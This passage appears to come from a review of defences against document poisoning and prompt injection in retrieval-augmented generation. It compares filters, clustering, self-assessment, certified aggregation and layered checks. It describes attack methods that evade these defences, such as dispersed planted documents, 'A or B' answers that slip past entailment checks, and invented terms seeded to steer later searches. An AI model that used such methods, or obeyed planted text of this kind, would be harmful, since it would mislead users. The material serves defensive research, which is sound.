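Words with similar meanings count as matches. FilterRAG removes the document if the density is 0.2 or more.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a legitimate document consists of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia." The small model answers "Canberra", all six words match, and the density is 6/6 = 1, so FilterRAG would remove the document. It would keep an encyclopedia article with 400 different words and 60 matching occurrences, which has a density of 0.15. The filter is therefore more likely to remove short, direct answers, and a longer false document would be harder to detect.

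FilterRAG comes closer than the other filters discussed here to measuring a document's influence, because it records what the model would answer from that document alone. However, it does not test whether removing the document changes the final answer.

Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter on the same three question sets. They set up each search to return two planted and two genuine texts, then passed up to two of the texts that remained after filtering to the main model. With GPT-3.5, the filter reduced attack success from 82–94% to 3–9%. Accuracy was 3.2 to 7.5 percentage points lower than for an ordinary system with no planted texts. With LLaMA-3 on HotpotQA, it was 12.9 points lower.

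The filter's threshold strongly affected both accuracy and attack success. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, a threshold of 0.2 gave 84.0% accuracy and 9% attack success. Lowering it to 0.1 reduced attack success to 5%, but accuracy fell to 62.4% because the filter removed many legitimate texts. Raising it to 0.3 increased attack success to 20%. A developer without examples of an attack would find it hard to choose the right value.

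A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the single threshold with a classifier trained on density, perplexity and two other features. With GPT-3.5, its accuracy was within about two points of the system's accuracy without planted texts. However, the training examples included planted texts written for the same questions in the style of the same attack. Edemacu and colleagues leave other kinds of poisoning to future work, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar kind.

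### Clusters of similar documents

TrustRAG first divides the retrieved documents into two groups with k-means clustering. The method picks two centres, assigns each document's embedding to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG flags a very tight group as suspicious. Before removing the group, it checks how much wording the documents share, since a group with one planted document and several genuine ones should share less than a group of planted copies.

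The language model then assesses the remaining documents. The table shows results from Zhou and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. A poison rate of 20% means one planted document.

| Poison rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, clustering only | Attack success, full TrustRAG | Accuracy, full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | – | 82% |
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% | 82% |
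| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% | 83% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% | 84% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% | 85% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |

Clustering worked far better against two planted documents than against one, because a single document has no copies to match it with. With GPT-4o, clustering reduced the success rate of a single planted document only from 39% to 35%.

GuardRAG, the filter from Jiao and colleagues, does not force the documents into two groups. In the Schmeichel example, it works like this:

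1. It retrieves ten documents instead of five and removes near-duplicates, meaning those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
2. It measures the distance from each document's embedding to its nearest neighbour. The five planted passages have distances between 0.32 and 0.36, and the others have distances between 0.61 and 0.95.
3. It sorts these distances, finds the largest gap and takes the midpoint as a threshold: (0.3623 + 0.6105) / 2 = 0.4864.
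4. It merges documents into groups for as long as the average distance between two groups stays within the threshold. The planted passages form one group, and every other passage remains alone.
5. It scores each group of at least three documents and removes the one with the highest score.

The score is:

suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the question and the group's average embedding, and spread is the average distance from the group's centre. Large, tight groups that match the question well get the highest scores. In the example, GuardRAG removes the five false passages, and the model answers correctly from the rest.

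If the threshold in step 3 exceeds 0.702, GuardRAG sets it to zero, so no groups form. Jiao and colleagues chose this limit by measuring the distances between honest documents retrieved for 300 other questions.

They also checked whether planted documents cluster. In 896 of 900 cases, covering three attacks and three question sets, the planted documents were closer to one another than to the honest ones. In 862 cases, they all fell into a single group. This is strong evidence that planted documents cluster under those attacks, but the documents for each question came from one procedure with one false answer, so they were likely to be similar.

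### From three planted documents to five

In Jiao and colleagues' terms, the poisoned-document filtering rate is the filter's recall, the share of retrieved planted documents it removes. The clean filtering rate is its false-positive rate, the share of retrieved clean documents it removes. In the Schmeichel example, the first is 100% and the second is 0%.

The figures come from tests by GuardRAG's own developers, who used 100 questions from each dataset and either three or five planted documents. All the systems in the table received ten documents, so the attacker controlled 30% or 50% of them.

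| Model and question set | Attack success with 3 planted, no defence | Attack success with 3 planted, GuardRAG | Attack success with 5 planted, no defence | Attack success with 5 planted, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 32% | 6% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 22% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, MS MARCO | 22% | 12% | 23% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 74% | 3% | 77% | 6% |
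| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 68% | 4% | 80% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, MS MARCO | 72% | 12% | 87% | 8% |

Planting more documents helped the attacker little against GuardRAG, presumably because a larger group of planted documents is easier to find. On HotpotQA, GuardRAG removed all the planted documents and 3% of the honest ones, whether the attacker planted five documents or fewer. Against ReliabilityRAG, one of the defences used for comparison, increasing the number to five raised attack success with GPT-4o on HotpotQA from 16% to 46%. Accuracy with GuardRAG stayed between 80% and 94%, although with GPT-4o it fell by eight percentage points on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions when more documents were planted.

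For Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA with three planted documents, retrieving ten documents instead of five without the filter lowered attack success only from 76% to 74%. Filtering the original five lowered it to 8%, but accuracy was just 60%, probably because so little genuine material remained. Retrieving ten documents and filtering them gave 3% attack success and 86% accuracy.

The experiments don't test attacks with one or two planted documents, or with more than five. More than five would give the attacker a majority of the ten retrieved documents. GuardRAG can't isolate one or two, because it ignores groups smaller than three. The attack in *InceptionRAG* needed only two documents, and WARP edited a single Reddit thread.

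GuardRAG can also mistake agreement among genuine passages for an attack. One question asks which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages say Montgomery County, and four genuine ones give the right answer, Lehigh County. All nine are so similar that GuardRAG groups them together and removes them, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answers "Lehigh County", presumably from memory. This counts as a complete success on the two usual measures, filtering rate and accuracy, even though GuardRAG removed the evidence for the right answer.

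Jiao and colleagues then tested GuardRAG without an attacker. Accuracy was 90% with the original documents and stayed at 90% when they added near-identical copies of correct passages. When they added paraphrases of correct passages instead, the filter removed 35.6% of the honest documents, and accuracy fell to 72%. News stories, product specifications and medical guidelines often repeat the same facts in different words, so this problem could be common on the web.

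### Using what the model already knows

A single fluent document will pass most wording and cluster tests, but it may still contradict other documents or the model's own knowledge. After clustering, TrustRAG has the language model write down information about the question from its training before it receives any documents. The model then groups this information and the retrieved documents by the facts they agree on, and discards what conflicts or is irrelevant. Finally, it chooses whether to answer from its own knowledge or from the documents.

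This self-assessment provides most of TrustRAG's protection against a single planted document. On Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was 50% after clustering, and self-assessment lowered it to 9%.

However, the same model could answer 70% of those questions with no documents at all. At a 100% poison rate, TrustRAG's clustering alone gave 67% accuracy, about what one would expect if the model were answering from memory. The full system reached 83%, so the later steps helped, but on questions the model could often already answer.

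People usually add retrieval for questions the model cannot answer, such as those about recent events or a company's own files. For such questions, a true document may contradict the model's outdated knowledge, while a false one contradicts nothing the model knows. A fairer test would use facts from after the model's training ended and include some true documents that update older facts.

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, try to avoid removing honest documents by requiring two signs of poisoning. Their system has a language model extract three things from each document: the people, places and other entities it mentions, its apparent purpose, and the relations between the entities. It then applies two stages:

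- **Before retrieval**, one filter looks for tight clusters. Another has a language model compare the document's pattern of entities and relations with those of ten documents that a person has checked. The system removes a document only if both filters flag it.
- **Before answering**, the language model checks whether each retrieved document fits the question, the other documents and its own knowledge. It ignores those it judges poisoned, conflicting or irrelevant.

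The idea behind the comparison is that honest documents connect their facts closely, while false claims tend to be loosely connected to the surrounding text. This may be true of documents generated in bulk, but a careful attacker can write a coherent false page. In the paper's explanation, the cluster filter removes documents packed tightly around the centre of their cluster, but the published formula selects those far from the centre.

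Si and colleagues tested five language models on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. At a 100% poison rate, attack success ranged from 0% to 10.9%. At 20% it ranged from 0% to 21.8%, and the smallest model, Qwen-7B, did worst. As with TrustRAG, a small amount of poison was often harder to defend against than a large amount. Accuracy without an attack was between 76% and 98%.

SeCon-RAG's second stage reduced attack success more than its first. On HotpotQA with a 100% poison rate, attack success with Mistral-12B was 8% for the full system, 25% without the first stage and 56% without the second. Like TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG therefore depends heavily on the model's ability to recognise a false answer.

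The Evaluation Agent from Giri and colleagues (August 2026) combines entailment tests with signs of poisoning in a single trust score. In principle, a contradiction could then lower a document's score even if its wording is ordinary. But entailment tests can only compare a claim with other text, so a false claim that no other text mentions would be difficult to catch.

### Comparing the results

The next table gives results for HotpotQA. Every row comes from the filter's own developers, and a dash means their main results do not include the figure.

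| Filter and model | Planted documents | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter | Accuracy with filter, under attack | Accuracy with filter, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% poison rate | 99% | 4% | 67% | 74% |
| SeCon-RAG, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% poison rate | 96.4% | 10.9% | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| FilterRAG, GPT-3.5 | 2 of 4 retrieved | 94% | 8.2% | 88.1% | – |
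| RAGuard, GPT-3.5 | 5 per question, 15 retrieved | – | – | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| GuardRAG, Llama-2-13B | 5 of 10 retrieved | 77% | 6% | 88% | 90% |

These rows cannot be used to rank the filters, because the studies used different models and different shares of planted documents. They probably also counted correct answers differently. Without planted texts or a filter, GPT-3.5 answered 91.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly in the experiments by Edemacu and colleagues, compared with the 99.8% reported for RAGuard.

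Attack success rates can mislead even within one study. In a GuardRAG test on Natural Questions, GPT-5's output contained the correct answer 99% of the time and the attacker's answer 13% of the time, so at least 12% of the outputs contained both. GPT-5 may have mentioned the attacker's answer only to reject it, but such an output would still count as a successful attack.

Two teams reran TrustRAG while testing their own filters and got rather different results. Cheng and colleagues found that it removed 92.1% to 98.4% of planted texts, but also 55.2% to 68.6% of legitimate ones. Even without an attack, it removed 20.5% of legitimate texts on Natural Questions and 47.2% on MS MARCO. With GPT-3.5, TrustRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions under attack was 56.2%.

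Si and colleagues measured 80.0% for TrustRAG on the same question set with GPT-4o at a 100% poison rate. Both results could be right, since a stronger model can answer more from memory when a filter has removed the evidence. In their comparison, SeCon-RAG's attack success rate was equal to or lower than TrustRAG's in all 15 tests at a 20% poison rate, but higher in four of the 15 at 100%. Both teams had an interest in showing that TrustRAG could be improved.

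*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced RAG Security Bench, a broader comparison that covers 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded ones. Some of the attacks plant a chosen false answer, while others are meant to make the system refuse to answer.

Filters that only detect and remove poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most of the attacks. Changes to the prompt or the retrieval procedure worked against attacks that cause refusals, but gave limited protection against false answers. Hybrid defences, which combine detection with such changes, did best but only partly reduced the damage. These results are much less encouraging than those from the developers' own tests.

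The benchmark appeared in 2025 and does not cover GuardRAG. It is also not fully independent of RAGuard, because Minghong Fang and Zhuqing Liu worked on both. Still, its results are a good reason to discount a filter's reported performance until other researchers have tested the filter against several attacks.

Adding correct documents to the collection was a surprisingly effective defence. With no defence, the standard attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets and 81% of HotpotQA targets. After a medium-sized expansion with correct texts close to the questions, those rates fell to 11% and 20%. One attack tuned for individual texts remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% on Natural Questions and from 99% to 47% on HotpotQA.

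But GuardRAG removed legitimate evidence because many correct documents covered the same fact. A system with good coverage of a topic might therefore be safer without a cluster filter, at least against attacks that plant only a few documents. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Attacks that adapt to the filters

Jiao and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on GuardRAG. In one, they split five planted documents into a group of three and a group of two, which hardly helped the attack. The filter still removed 99% of the planted documents, and the attack succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 76% without a defence.

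In the stronger attack, the attacker could see how GuardRAG responded and chose five documents that were less alike. The filter removed 72% of the planted documents, attack success was 23% instead of 77%, and accuracy was 64%. GuardRAG was still useful, but this attacker had only 15 candidate documents to choose from and had to make all five support the same false answer.

*CamoDocs* (August 2026) reports success against seven defences with planted documents that avoid the clustering these filters rely on. Checking for clusters therefore seems useful mainly against attackers who plant many similar, undisguised documents. It may still be worth doing, since such attacks are probably common, but a low score is weak evidence about a document from a careful attacker.

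Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard also withstands two adaptive attacks. Its similarity test exploits the fact that a document must resemble the question to rank well. The perplexity test is easier to evade, because the attacker can write fluent text, as in the WARP experiments.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) reports that surface filters had zero recall on attacks that manipulate meaning. These filters check how a text is written, and a false statement can be written in the same way as a true one.

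Contradictions between pages are harder to remove. An attacker who wants the system to give the wrong county can change the style, length and vocabulary of every planted page, but those pages must still contradict any page that gives the right county. TrustRAG offers some support for this, since attack success on Natural Questions with Mistral-12B stayed between 1% and 9% when Zhou and colleagues varied the meaning, reasoning and style of the planted documents.

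This protection works only if a correct answer is available, either in another document or in the model's memory, and the model favors it over the false one. Both conditions will often hold for questions about a county or a football award, but neither held for the invented criterion in the power station experiment.

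## What can be proved about filtering and combining checks

GuardRAG removed fewer planted documents once the attacker adapted to it, and the same could happen to any filter tested only against particular attacks. A proof can cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has tried. Its practical value depends on whether the limit and the other assumptions hold.

Proofs about RAG usually assume the same setting. The system retrieves k documents for a question, and the attacker controls at most k′ of them. The attacker can write anything in those documents and may know the model, the defence and the question. At least k − k′ of the retrieved documents are therefore honest.

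The limit applies to documents that reach the model, so the proofs don't cover how hard it is to get a page retrieved. They also give no guarantee if the attacker fills every slot, as in the main tests by Zou and colleagues.

### Answering from each document separately

In an ordinary RAG system, one planted document shares a prompt with the others and can change how the model reads them all. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. With ten documents, one planted document can corrupt only one of the ten separate answers.

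For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose nine honest documents give six votes to answer A and three to answer B. One planted document can raise B to four votes, so A still wins. The result is certain whenever

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

where both counts include only the honest documents. If the honest votes split five to four, one planted document could produce a tie, and there is no guarantee.

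Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings with the same meaning. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions.

**Keyword aggregation** extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards rare keywords, and the model writes the final answer from the rest without seeing any documents. By default, a keyword in a short answer must appear in at least min(0.2 × n, 3) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With ten such answers, the threshold is two.

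To prove a guarantee, Xiang and colleagues sort the keywords from the honest answers into three groups. Some reach the vote threshold whatever the attacker does, some cannot reach it even with the attacker's help, and the rest reach it or not depending on what the attacker does. The certification procedure tries every combination of keywords from the third group, has the model answer from each, and records the worst score, τ. If there are too many combinations, it sets τ to zero.

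Their theorem states that τ is a true lower bound:

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every answer r′ the attacker can cause

M scores an answer against the reference answer a. For short questions, M is 1 if the output contains a and 0 otherwise.

**Decoding aggregation** works one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when reading each document separately. Each planted document can add at most 1 to a token's total, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the other documents give the leading token an advantage greater than k′ + η, where k′ is the number of planted documents and η is a margin set by the developer, the attacker cannot change the choice. When the advantage across all documents is η or less, the system uses the token the model would choose without any documents. A second theorem gives the same kind of lower bound for this method. To compute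 it, the procedure follows every token sequence the attacker could cause and takes the worst score, or records zero if the attacker could insert a token of their own.

Both theorems require a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Xiang and colleagues tested them on 100 questions from each question set, with one planted document among ten. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

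| Question set and method | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under prompt injection | Accuracy under poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, majority vote | 81% | 71% | – | – |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 71% | 38% | 72% | 72% |
| Natural Questions, short answers, keywords | 61% | 26% | 62% | 64% |

RobustRAG made a large difference on the short-answer version of RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news. Ordinary RAG's accuracy there fell from 69% to 5% under prompt injection and to 16% under poisoning.

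The certified figure means that for 38% of the questions, no attacker with one document can spoil the answer. Two attacks that were tested left 72% of the answers correct. The true worst-case accuracy is between these two figures, and for about a third of the questions, nobody knows whether a better attack could spoil the answer.

Certified accuracy fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten documents. Keyword aggregation can fail with only two planted documents, since a false word they share can pass a threshold of two. A higher threshold would block that word but would also discard more keywords from genuine documents.

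The certification procedure needs the reference answer and a set of documents known to be honest. A deployed system has neither, so certified accuracy measures performance on a test set and can't show a user whether a particular answer is safe.

### Choosing the largest consistent group

Reducing documents to keywords loses information, especially in long answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, therefore use the separate answers only to choose documents:

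1. The model answers the question from each document alone. The system drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
2. An entailment model compares every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the system draws a line between the two documents.
3. The system finds the largest group of documents with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
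4. The model writes the final answer from the documents in that group.

Finding the largest group can mean checking every possible subset. Twenty documents have about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds, but the number doubles with each extra document.

Shen and colleagues prove two results about this method. One is that the system selects exactly the honest documents if the entailment model makes no mistakes and k′ < k/2. Honest answers do not contradict one another, so the k − k′ honest documents form a consistent group. Every planted answer contradicts every honest one, so any consistent group that includes a planted document contains only planted documents. It has at most k′ members, so the honest group is larger.

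The other theorem allows for mistakes but limits the attacker to a fifth of the documents. Let m be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the entailment model sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some μ between 0 and ½ and some δ between 0 and 1, with e ≈ 2.718. For large enough k, the chance that a planted document enters the selected group then falls exponentially as k grows.

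The proof shows that two kinds of failure are unlikely. First, false contradictions could break up the honest group, but each removes at most one document, and they are rare when ε₁ is low. Second, a planted document could join a large honest group, but only if the entailment model misses its contradiction with every honest document in the group. If the misses are independent, this becomes less likely with each additional honest document.

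The guarantee is weak for small searches. With ten documents, two of them planted, m is 8. Setting μ to ¼ requires ε₁ to be below 3.1% and ε₂ to be below about 23%. Even then, the proof's bound on the chance that the honest group breaks up is exp(−μ(m − 1)/6), which is 75%. Getting this bound below 1% with the same μ would require 112 honest documents, far more than exact search can handle, and an ε₁ below 0.22%, a very low error rate for a language model.

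For small searches, Shen and colleagues used simulations instead. They generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. Planted documents almost never entered the largest group until the attacker controlled more than about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty.

However, both the proof and the simulations treat the entailment model's errors as independent. If seven honest documents all give the answer "1966", the model compares the planted answer with the same text seven times and will probably give the same result each time. With ε₂ at 20%, all seven comparisons would miss about once in 78,000 cases if the errors were independent, but 20% of the time if the results were always identical.

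An attacker can try to cause such a shared miss. If the right answer is A, the entailment model rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting it. Shen and colleagues tested the sampling version of their method, described below, against planted documents that made the model answer "A or B". When the planted document ranked first, the system selected it for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose A when it read "A or B" alongside documents that supported A.

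### An illustration with ten documents

In this invented example, someone asks which air purifier is best for a small flat. Seven of the ten retrieved documents are honest and three come from one attacker, who promotes Model X. The entailment model makes no mistakes.

| Documents | Recommendation if the honest reviewers agree | Recommendation if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2, honest | Model A | Model A |
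| Ranks 3 and 4, honest | Model A | Model B |
| Ranks 5 and 6, honest | Model A | Model C |
| Rank 7, honest | Model A | Model D |
| Ranks 8 to 10, planted | Model X | Model X |
| **Largest consistent group** | **Seven honest documents** | **Three planted documents** |

When the honest reviewers agree, each of their seven documents contradicts all three planted ones. The largest consistent group contains the seven honest documents, so the system recommends Model A. The theorem for a perfect entailment model covers this case because fewer than half of the ten documents are planted, but the theorem that allows for mistakes does not, because more than a fifth are planted.

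When the honest reviewers disagree, 18 of the 21 pairs of honest documents contradict each other. At most two honest documents agree with each other, so the three planted documents form the largest group and the system recommends Model X. The planted documents' low ranks make no difference because rank only breaks ties. The attacker still controls only three documents, but the theorem no longer applies because it assumes that honest documents agree.

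The attacker therefore needs only more documents than the largest group of honest documents that agree, which can be fewer than half of the total. That group may include nearly every relevant page for a question about when a bridge opened, but it may be very small for product recommendations. False corroboration is thus especially useful to an attacker when honest sources disagree (see "Simulated web searches with false authority and false agreement").

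RobustRAG would also handle the divided reviewers poorly. A majority vote would choose Model X by three votes to two. Keyword aggregation would send A, B, C and X to the model and leave the choice to it.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that questions with several valid answers are a problem. They write that their algorithm would then favour the view with the highest-ranked support, but it does so only when the groups are equally large. They suggest that a future system could look for several large groups and present each view, or ask the user to clarify the question. This seems better than choosing one view when reviewers are divided.

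They also suggest giving higher-ranked documents more weight when comparing groups. If the weights ran from 10 for the top document to 1 for the bottom one, Model A's two documents would total 19 and Model X's three would total 6. The attacker would then need documents that rank high as well as agree, but could get high ranks by editing an established page, as in the WARP attack.

### Measured results with real search results

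Shen and colleagues compared their method with RobustRAG on 500 questions from Natural Questions, using ten Google results per question. One result contained an injected instruction to give a false answer.

| Model and method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary RAG | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG with keywords | 46.4% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
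| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG with keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG was more accurate than RobustRAG in every column, and it reduced accuracy little or not at all when there was no attack. The difference was larger for short biographies, which GPT-4o scored out of 100. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 and RobustRAG 61.2, probably because it is hard to write a good biography from a list of keywords.

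The value of k can also be misleading because many real search results are not useful. On average, only 31% of the documents for Natural Questions and 26% of those for RealtimeQA contained the right answer. In a typical set of ten, three planted documents could therefore match or outnumber the useful ones. Xiang and colleagues likewise note that a robust answer is possible only if useful honest documents outnumber malicious ones.

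For tests with several planted documents, Shen and colleagues replaced the unhelpful results with paraphrases of useful ones, so the honest documents agreed more than they would in an ordinary search. With four of ten documents planted at the lowest ranks, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52%, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, ReliabilityRAG did much worse with five of ten documents planted, a share that neither theorem covers.

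For larger searches, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents from the top 50, favouring higher-ranked ones. The model answers from each sample, and the system looks for the largest consistent group of samples. If planted documents hold a share η of the total weight, a sample is clean, meaning it contains no planted documents, with probability (1 − η)². If η is 10%, each sample has an 81% chance of being clean, and at least half of the 20 are clean with probability at least 97.9%. The full guarantee also requires the final step to work whenever most of the samples are clean.

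In the experiments, each document had 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked just above it, so a planted document in first place held about 10% of the weight. Planted documents in the top three places would hold 27%, and the same calculation would guarantee a clean majority only 3% of the time. Three at the bottom of the list would hold 0.2%, and a clean majority would be guaranteed more than 99.9% of the time.

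The measured results with one planted document were much worse than the 97.9% suggests. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the system selected the planted document for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked 50th. Shen and colleagues point out that removing irrelevant documents increases the planted document's share of the weight. With the planted document ranked first, accuracy was still 55.2%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary RAG.

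*PRA-RAG* (2026) continues this approach with another aggregation method that it claims is provably robust. Its default experiment poisons one of eight retrieved texts, so it also tests an attacker who controls a small share of the results.

### Searches with several rounds

These proofs assume a fixed question and a fixed set of honest documents that the system would retrieve for it. A search agent writes its next query after reading the previous results, so the attacker may be able to influence both the query and which honest documents it retrieves.

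Suppose nine honest pages recommend Model A, and the attacker has one page that also recommends Model A but mentions the invented "smoke rebound index". When asked for the best purifier, the model gives the same answer from each of the ten pages. The attacker's page contradicts none of the others, so ReliabilityRAG keeps it, and the answer is still correct. The agent then searches for the index and retrieves ten pages, all by the attacker. k′ has risen from 1 in the first round to 10, and the ten pages all agree with one another.

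Extending a guarantee to the second round would require a limit on k′ for every query the agent might write, including queries about obscure terms. It would also require proof that planted text had not influenced the query. RobustRAG's theorems don't provide that proof. They guarantee a minimum score for the answer, but an answer can contain the right product and still mention the attacker's index.

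Xiang and colleagues limit their study to questions that a single document can answer. For harder questions, they suggest splitting the question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. If the agent wrote all the simpler questions before reading any documents, the attacker could not change them, and each could have its own guarantee. But the agent could no longer follow up on what it learned, such as a purifier's ozone output.

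Small risks also add up over a long search. If each round had a 98% chance of staying safe, given that the earlier rounds were safe, a search of 30 rounds would stay safe only 55% of the time.

### Two checks in series

Many systems run several checks one after another, and an attack has to get past all of them. For two checks,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

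Suppose one check misses 20% of attacks and the next misses 30%. Out of 100 attacks, 20 get past the first check. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second check misses 30% of those 20, so 6 attacks succeed. If every attack that the first check misses also gets past the second, all 20 succeed. The second check then stops no additional attacks, even though it catches 70% of attacks on its own.

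In general, with miss rates a and b and a correlation ρ between the misses,

P(both miss) = ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

For these rates, a correlation of 0.3 gives a combined miss rate of 11.5%, and a correlation of 0.76 gives the 20% result. Developers can measure the combined rate directly by running the second check on attacks that got past the first.

Checks that use different methods can still make the same errors. For example, neither injection detection nor query anchoring reduced the success of agenda seeding in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. The two stages of TrustRAG complemented each other better, since self-assessment stopped most of the single-document attacks that got past clustering.

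Average miss rates also depend on the mix of attacks in the test. An attacker who finds one kind of page that passes both checks can use it every time, and the 6% miss rate from a mixed test set would no longer apply.

### Memory from one check to the next

A check may miss an attack because each step looks harmless on its own. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, built a system that carries suspicions from one step to the next. A separate language model inspects the user's query, the agent's planned action, the retrieved documents, the output of other tools and the final answer. At each point it approves the material, edits it or stops the task. It also updates a short written summary of its suspicions:

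Φₜ = f(Φₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the material at step t, Φₜ₋₁ is the earlier summary, and f is a call to the language model.

Singh and colleagues give two formal arguments for this design. One is that the best possible policy with memory is at least as good as the best without it, because a policy can always ignore its memory. The policy with memory can be strictly better when the same material deserves different treatment depending on what came before. The argument covers only the best possible policy, so it doesn't show that a language model's summaries will help. A summary that leaves out an important clue could mislead later checks.

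The other argument is that five checks by a filter without memory may catch no more attacks than one check. If an attack appears in equivalent forms at every step, the filter gives the same result each time, so its misses are perfectly correlated. A filter with memory can do better, because weak evidence from several steps may together be enough to trigger a refusal.

They tested memory and coverage on attacks that hide instructions in retrieved documents, but measured only three of the four combinations that a factorial test would normally include.

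| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No checks | 76.5% |
| Final answer only, no memory | 56.7% (assumed) |
| All five steps, no memory | 56.7% |
| Final answer only, with memory | 43.9% |
| All five steps, with memory | 30.3% |

Adding memory to a system that checked all five steps reduced attack success by 26.4 percentage points. Checking all five steps instead of only the final answer reduced it by 13.6 points when the system had memory.

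The table does not show that extra checks without memory are useless. Singh and colleagues derived the 56.7% for checking only the final answer from their theory, which assumes that every check receives the attack in an equivalent form. This assumption is doubtful here, because the user's query is harmless and the hidden instruction first appears in the retrieved documents. Checking only the final answer might have let more attacks through, in which case the extra checks did help.

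The size of the effects is also uncertain. The full system had an attack success rate of 30.3% in this test but 15.7% in the main results for the same benchmark and model. The paper does not explain the difference, which is larger than the 13.6-point gain from coverage. The 26.4-point gain from memory is harder to dismiss, but another team needs to replicate it.

Of the six types of attack in the main results, the system did best against harmful requests from users, cutting attack success from 59.0% to 4.1%. It did worst against attacks that give the agent a plausible reason to choose the wrong tool, cutting success only from 82.1% to 63.5%. Singh and colleagues attribute this weaker result to how closely such attacks resemble legitimate reasoning, even when the checker can see the whole history. They recommend fixed rules about which tools an agent may use.

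A page that gives an agent a plausible reason to run the wrong search poses a similar problem, but a research agent couldn't do its job if it were limited to a fixed list of permitted searches. Its memory could still record where an idea came from. Provenance tagging did this in the power station experiment, with limited success.

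## Simulated web searches with false authority and false agreement

An attacker needed to control only a second website to defeat provenance tagging. Researchers have tested this kind of false agreement more widely, along with false claims of authority, by planting pages in web search results.

### What the simulations can measure

In most of these tests, a program sits between the agent and the search engine. When the agent sends a query, the program fetches the real results and adds planted pages or replaces some of the real ones with them. The planted pages never appear on the public web, so nobody comes across a false medical claim by accident. The researchers can also show every model the same page.

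The simulation skips what may be the hardest part of a real attack, which is getting the page to rank. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, state this assumption openly and call it placement success. For a real attacker,

P(corrupted answer) = P(page appears in the results) × P(corrupted answer, given that the page appears)

If a page appeared in 1% of searches and corrupted 30% of the answers based on those searches, it would corrupt 0.3% of all answers. The simulations estimate how often a page corrupts an answer once it appears, but not how often it appears (see "Observations of real publishers, live web pages and deployed systems").

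### One unreliable page among real results

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to a single bad page. They built 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, indirect prompt injection and misinformation. Each case has a harmless question, an outcome to avoid and a page that GPT-4.1-mini wrote to cause that outcome. The simulation appended the page to the top five real results from the agent's first search and left later searches unchanged. A language model judged whether the final answer showed the unwanted outcome, and human reviewers agreed with its judgments more than 95% of the time.

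GPT-4.1-mini had the highest attack success rate of the 17 models, 90.5%, in the simplest set-up, which searches once for the user's exact words. The table shows the model's results in three set-ups.

| Set-up with GPT-4.1-mini | All five risks | Indirect prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
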